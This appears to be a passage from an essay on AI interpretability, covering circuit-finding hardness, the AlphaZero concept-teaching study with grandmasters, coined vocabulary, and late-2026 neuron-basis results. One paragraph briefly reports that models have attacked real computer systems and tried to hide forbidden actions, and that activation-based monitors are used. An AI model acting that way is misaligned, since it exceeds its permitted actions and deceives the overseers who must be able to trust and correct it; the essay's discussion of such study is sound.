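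These theorems are about the worst case, which includes networks built purely to be difficult. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the problem easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility in principle but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. An NP-complete problem also isn't always hard in practice. Engineers can translate the search for a circuit on a single input into a standard logic problem, for which good software exists, but this won't work for the version that covers every input.

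A good explanation doesn't have to be the smallest one, and researchers don't have to search blindly. The people who found the copyright tag in the horse pictures guessed what mattered and tested their guess. When someone proposes a circuit for one input, a single run is enough to check that it gives the same answer as the full network. Developers can also train networks with few connections, in which small circuits are easier to find. The hardness results are therefore a good reason to doubt any program that is supposed to find the smallest faithful circuit for any network, but a poor reason to think that nobody can explain a particular answer.

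Even a perfect search would return only a list of neurons. Someone would still have to say what those neurons respond to and whether the radiologist has a concept for it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

People may lack the concept that a deep explanation requires. Kovalerchuk and colleagues report an argument that even a perfect account of a model's causal reasoning might be beyond human abilities. They call the task of turning such an account into simple rules "a very complex and open question". Chess is a good place to study this problem because programs play much better than people, and we can check whether a lesson has improved someone's moves.

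AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for concepts that human players don't have, then tried to teach these to four of the world's best grandmasters. To find a concept, they did the following:

1. They took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered.
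2. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two. At each step, v · z⁺ had to be at least as large as v · z⁻, where z⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and z⁻ the activation in a worse one. A penalty kept most of the numbers in v at zero.
3. They kept the direction only if another program got better at such positions by studying examples of it.
4. They also required AlphaZero's own games to account for the direction better than games between people did.

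In the first phase of the lesson, each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, four puzzles on each. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's recommended moves. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
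| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The numbers are small, though, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The second set may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the last phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another one.

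In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempts the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and only then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakens the position around the opponent's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it. The same player's score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

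The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples rather than definitions. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write that these concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them. Their closest description of one concept is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A player can evidently begin to use such a concept before anyone can state it. That is progress toward understanding AlphaZero, but it isn't yet an explanation of the form "it has a mast, and masts belong to boats", because nobody has put into words how the concept leads to the move.

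It is also unclear how far the result extends. Schut and colleagues had already discarded concepts that another program failed to learn, and their pupils were exceptionally good at learning chess from examples. The experiment is evidence that people can learn some of a machine's concepts, but we can't infer from it how many they could never learn. It also doesn't fully establish that the new concepts caused AlphaZero's moves. The researchers strengthened concept directions inside the network and found that it solved more puzzles on the matching theme, but these were themes that people had already named.

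### New words and alien concepts

Schut and colleagues expect that other fields may need new language before people can learn a machine's concepts. In 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed coining new words for use with language models, arguing that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary. The words would name machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that people want to teach machines. In a small demonstration, they trained a language model on one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied.

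Chess players already use terms that mean nothing to a beginner. One is "Zwischenzug", the German word for an unexpected move inserted before the obvious one, which a club player can look for. A word coined for one of AlphaZero's concepts would at first mean as little to grandmasters as a neuron number. It would become a chess term once players could recognize new examples of the concept and correctly predict AlphaZero's moves in them.

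Whether a shallow explanation can be deepened depends on whether we allow the reader's vocabulary to grow. If a network relies on a lung texture that has no medical name, radiologists can't be given a deep explanation of it in their current vocabulary. But researchers might collect examples of the texture, name it, and find out which patients have it. This may take years, which is too long to help a patient being diagnosed now.

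There may also be concepts that no amount of teaching would get across, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. They call the view that such concepts don't matter much "Explanatory Optimism". The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behavior of an intelligence within a certain class of complexity, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as notebooks. The weak version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either version, and they leave it to others to define the class and what counts as "most".

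They model the idea on the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough time can also imitate a neural network by working through the arithmetic, but they would get the right output without understanding why it was right. An argument for Explanatory Optimism would have to show that people can understand whatever they can calculate, and the comparison with computers doesn't show this. The weak version may well be true, but for now the best reason to believe it is that researchers keep explaining individual cases.

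### The record by the end of 2026

Two of the leading groups that tried to understand whole networks have changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together to produce behavior. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

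Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. Several reasons for the shift toward translation have more to do with urgency than with any limit on what people can understand. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it did so, without waiting for a theory of the whole network.

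A complete account may have been so hard to get partly because an attribution graph covers only one prompt, and a circuit in a sparse model covers only one simple task. The most experienced teams, with full access to the weights, haven't produced a complete account of any large language model, though this doesn't prove that one is impossible.

In November 2026, however, several researchers reported that ordinary networks are easier to interpret than most of the field had thought. The usual complaint is that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1, an open language model, responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the Bible, which seem unrelated. The tool is called John the Ripper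 and the Bible question is about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise report that neurons are predictable and that people can describe them concisely. Cammarata, their colleague at Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and writes that we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. The essay also discusses a well-known image network in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the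 design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this outlook a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it because it sells interpretability tools, but the claims are specific enough for others to test.

If these results hold up, they remove one of the main reasons for thinking that networks are unreadable. A description of the whole network would still be too long for anyone to keep in mind. At 15 words each, descriptions of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would total 4.6 million words, and they would leave out how the neurons are connected. But an engineer who wants to explain one answer would need only the descriptions of the neurons that mattered for it, and could switch those neurons off to see whether the answer changes.
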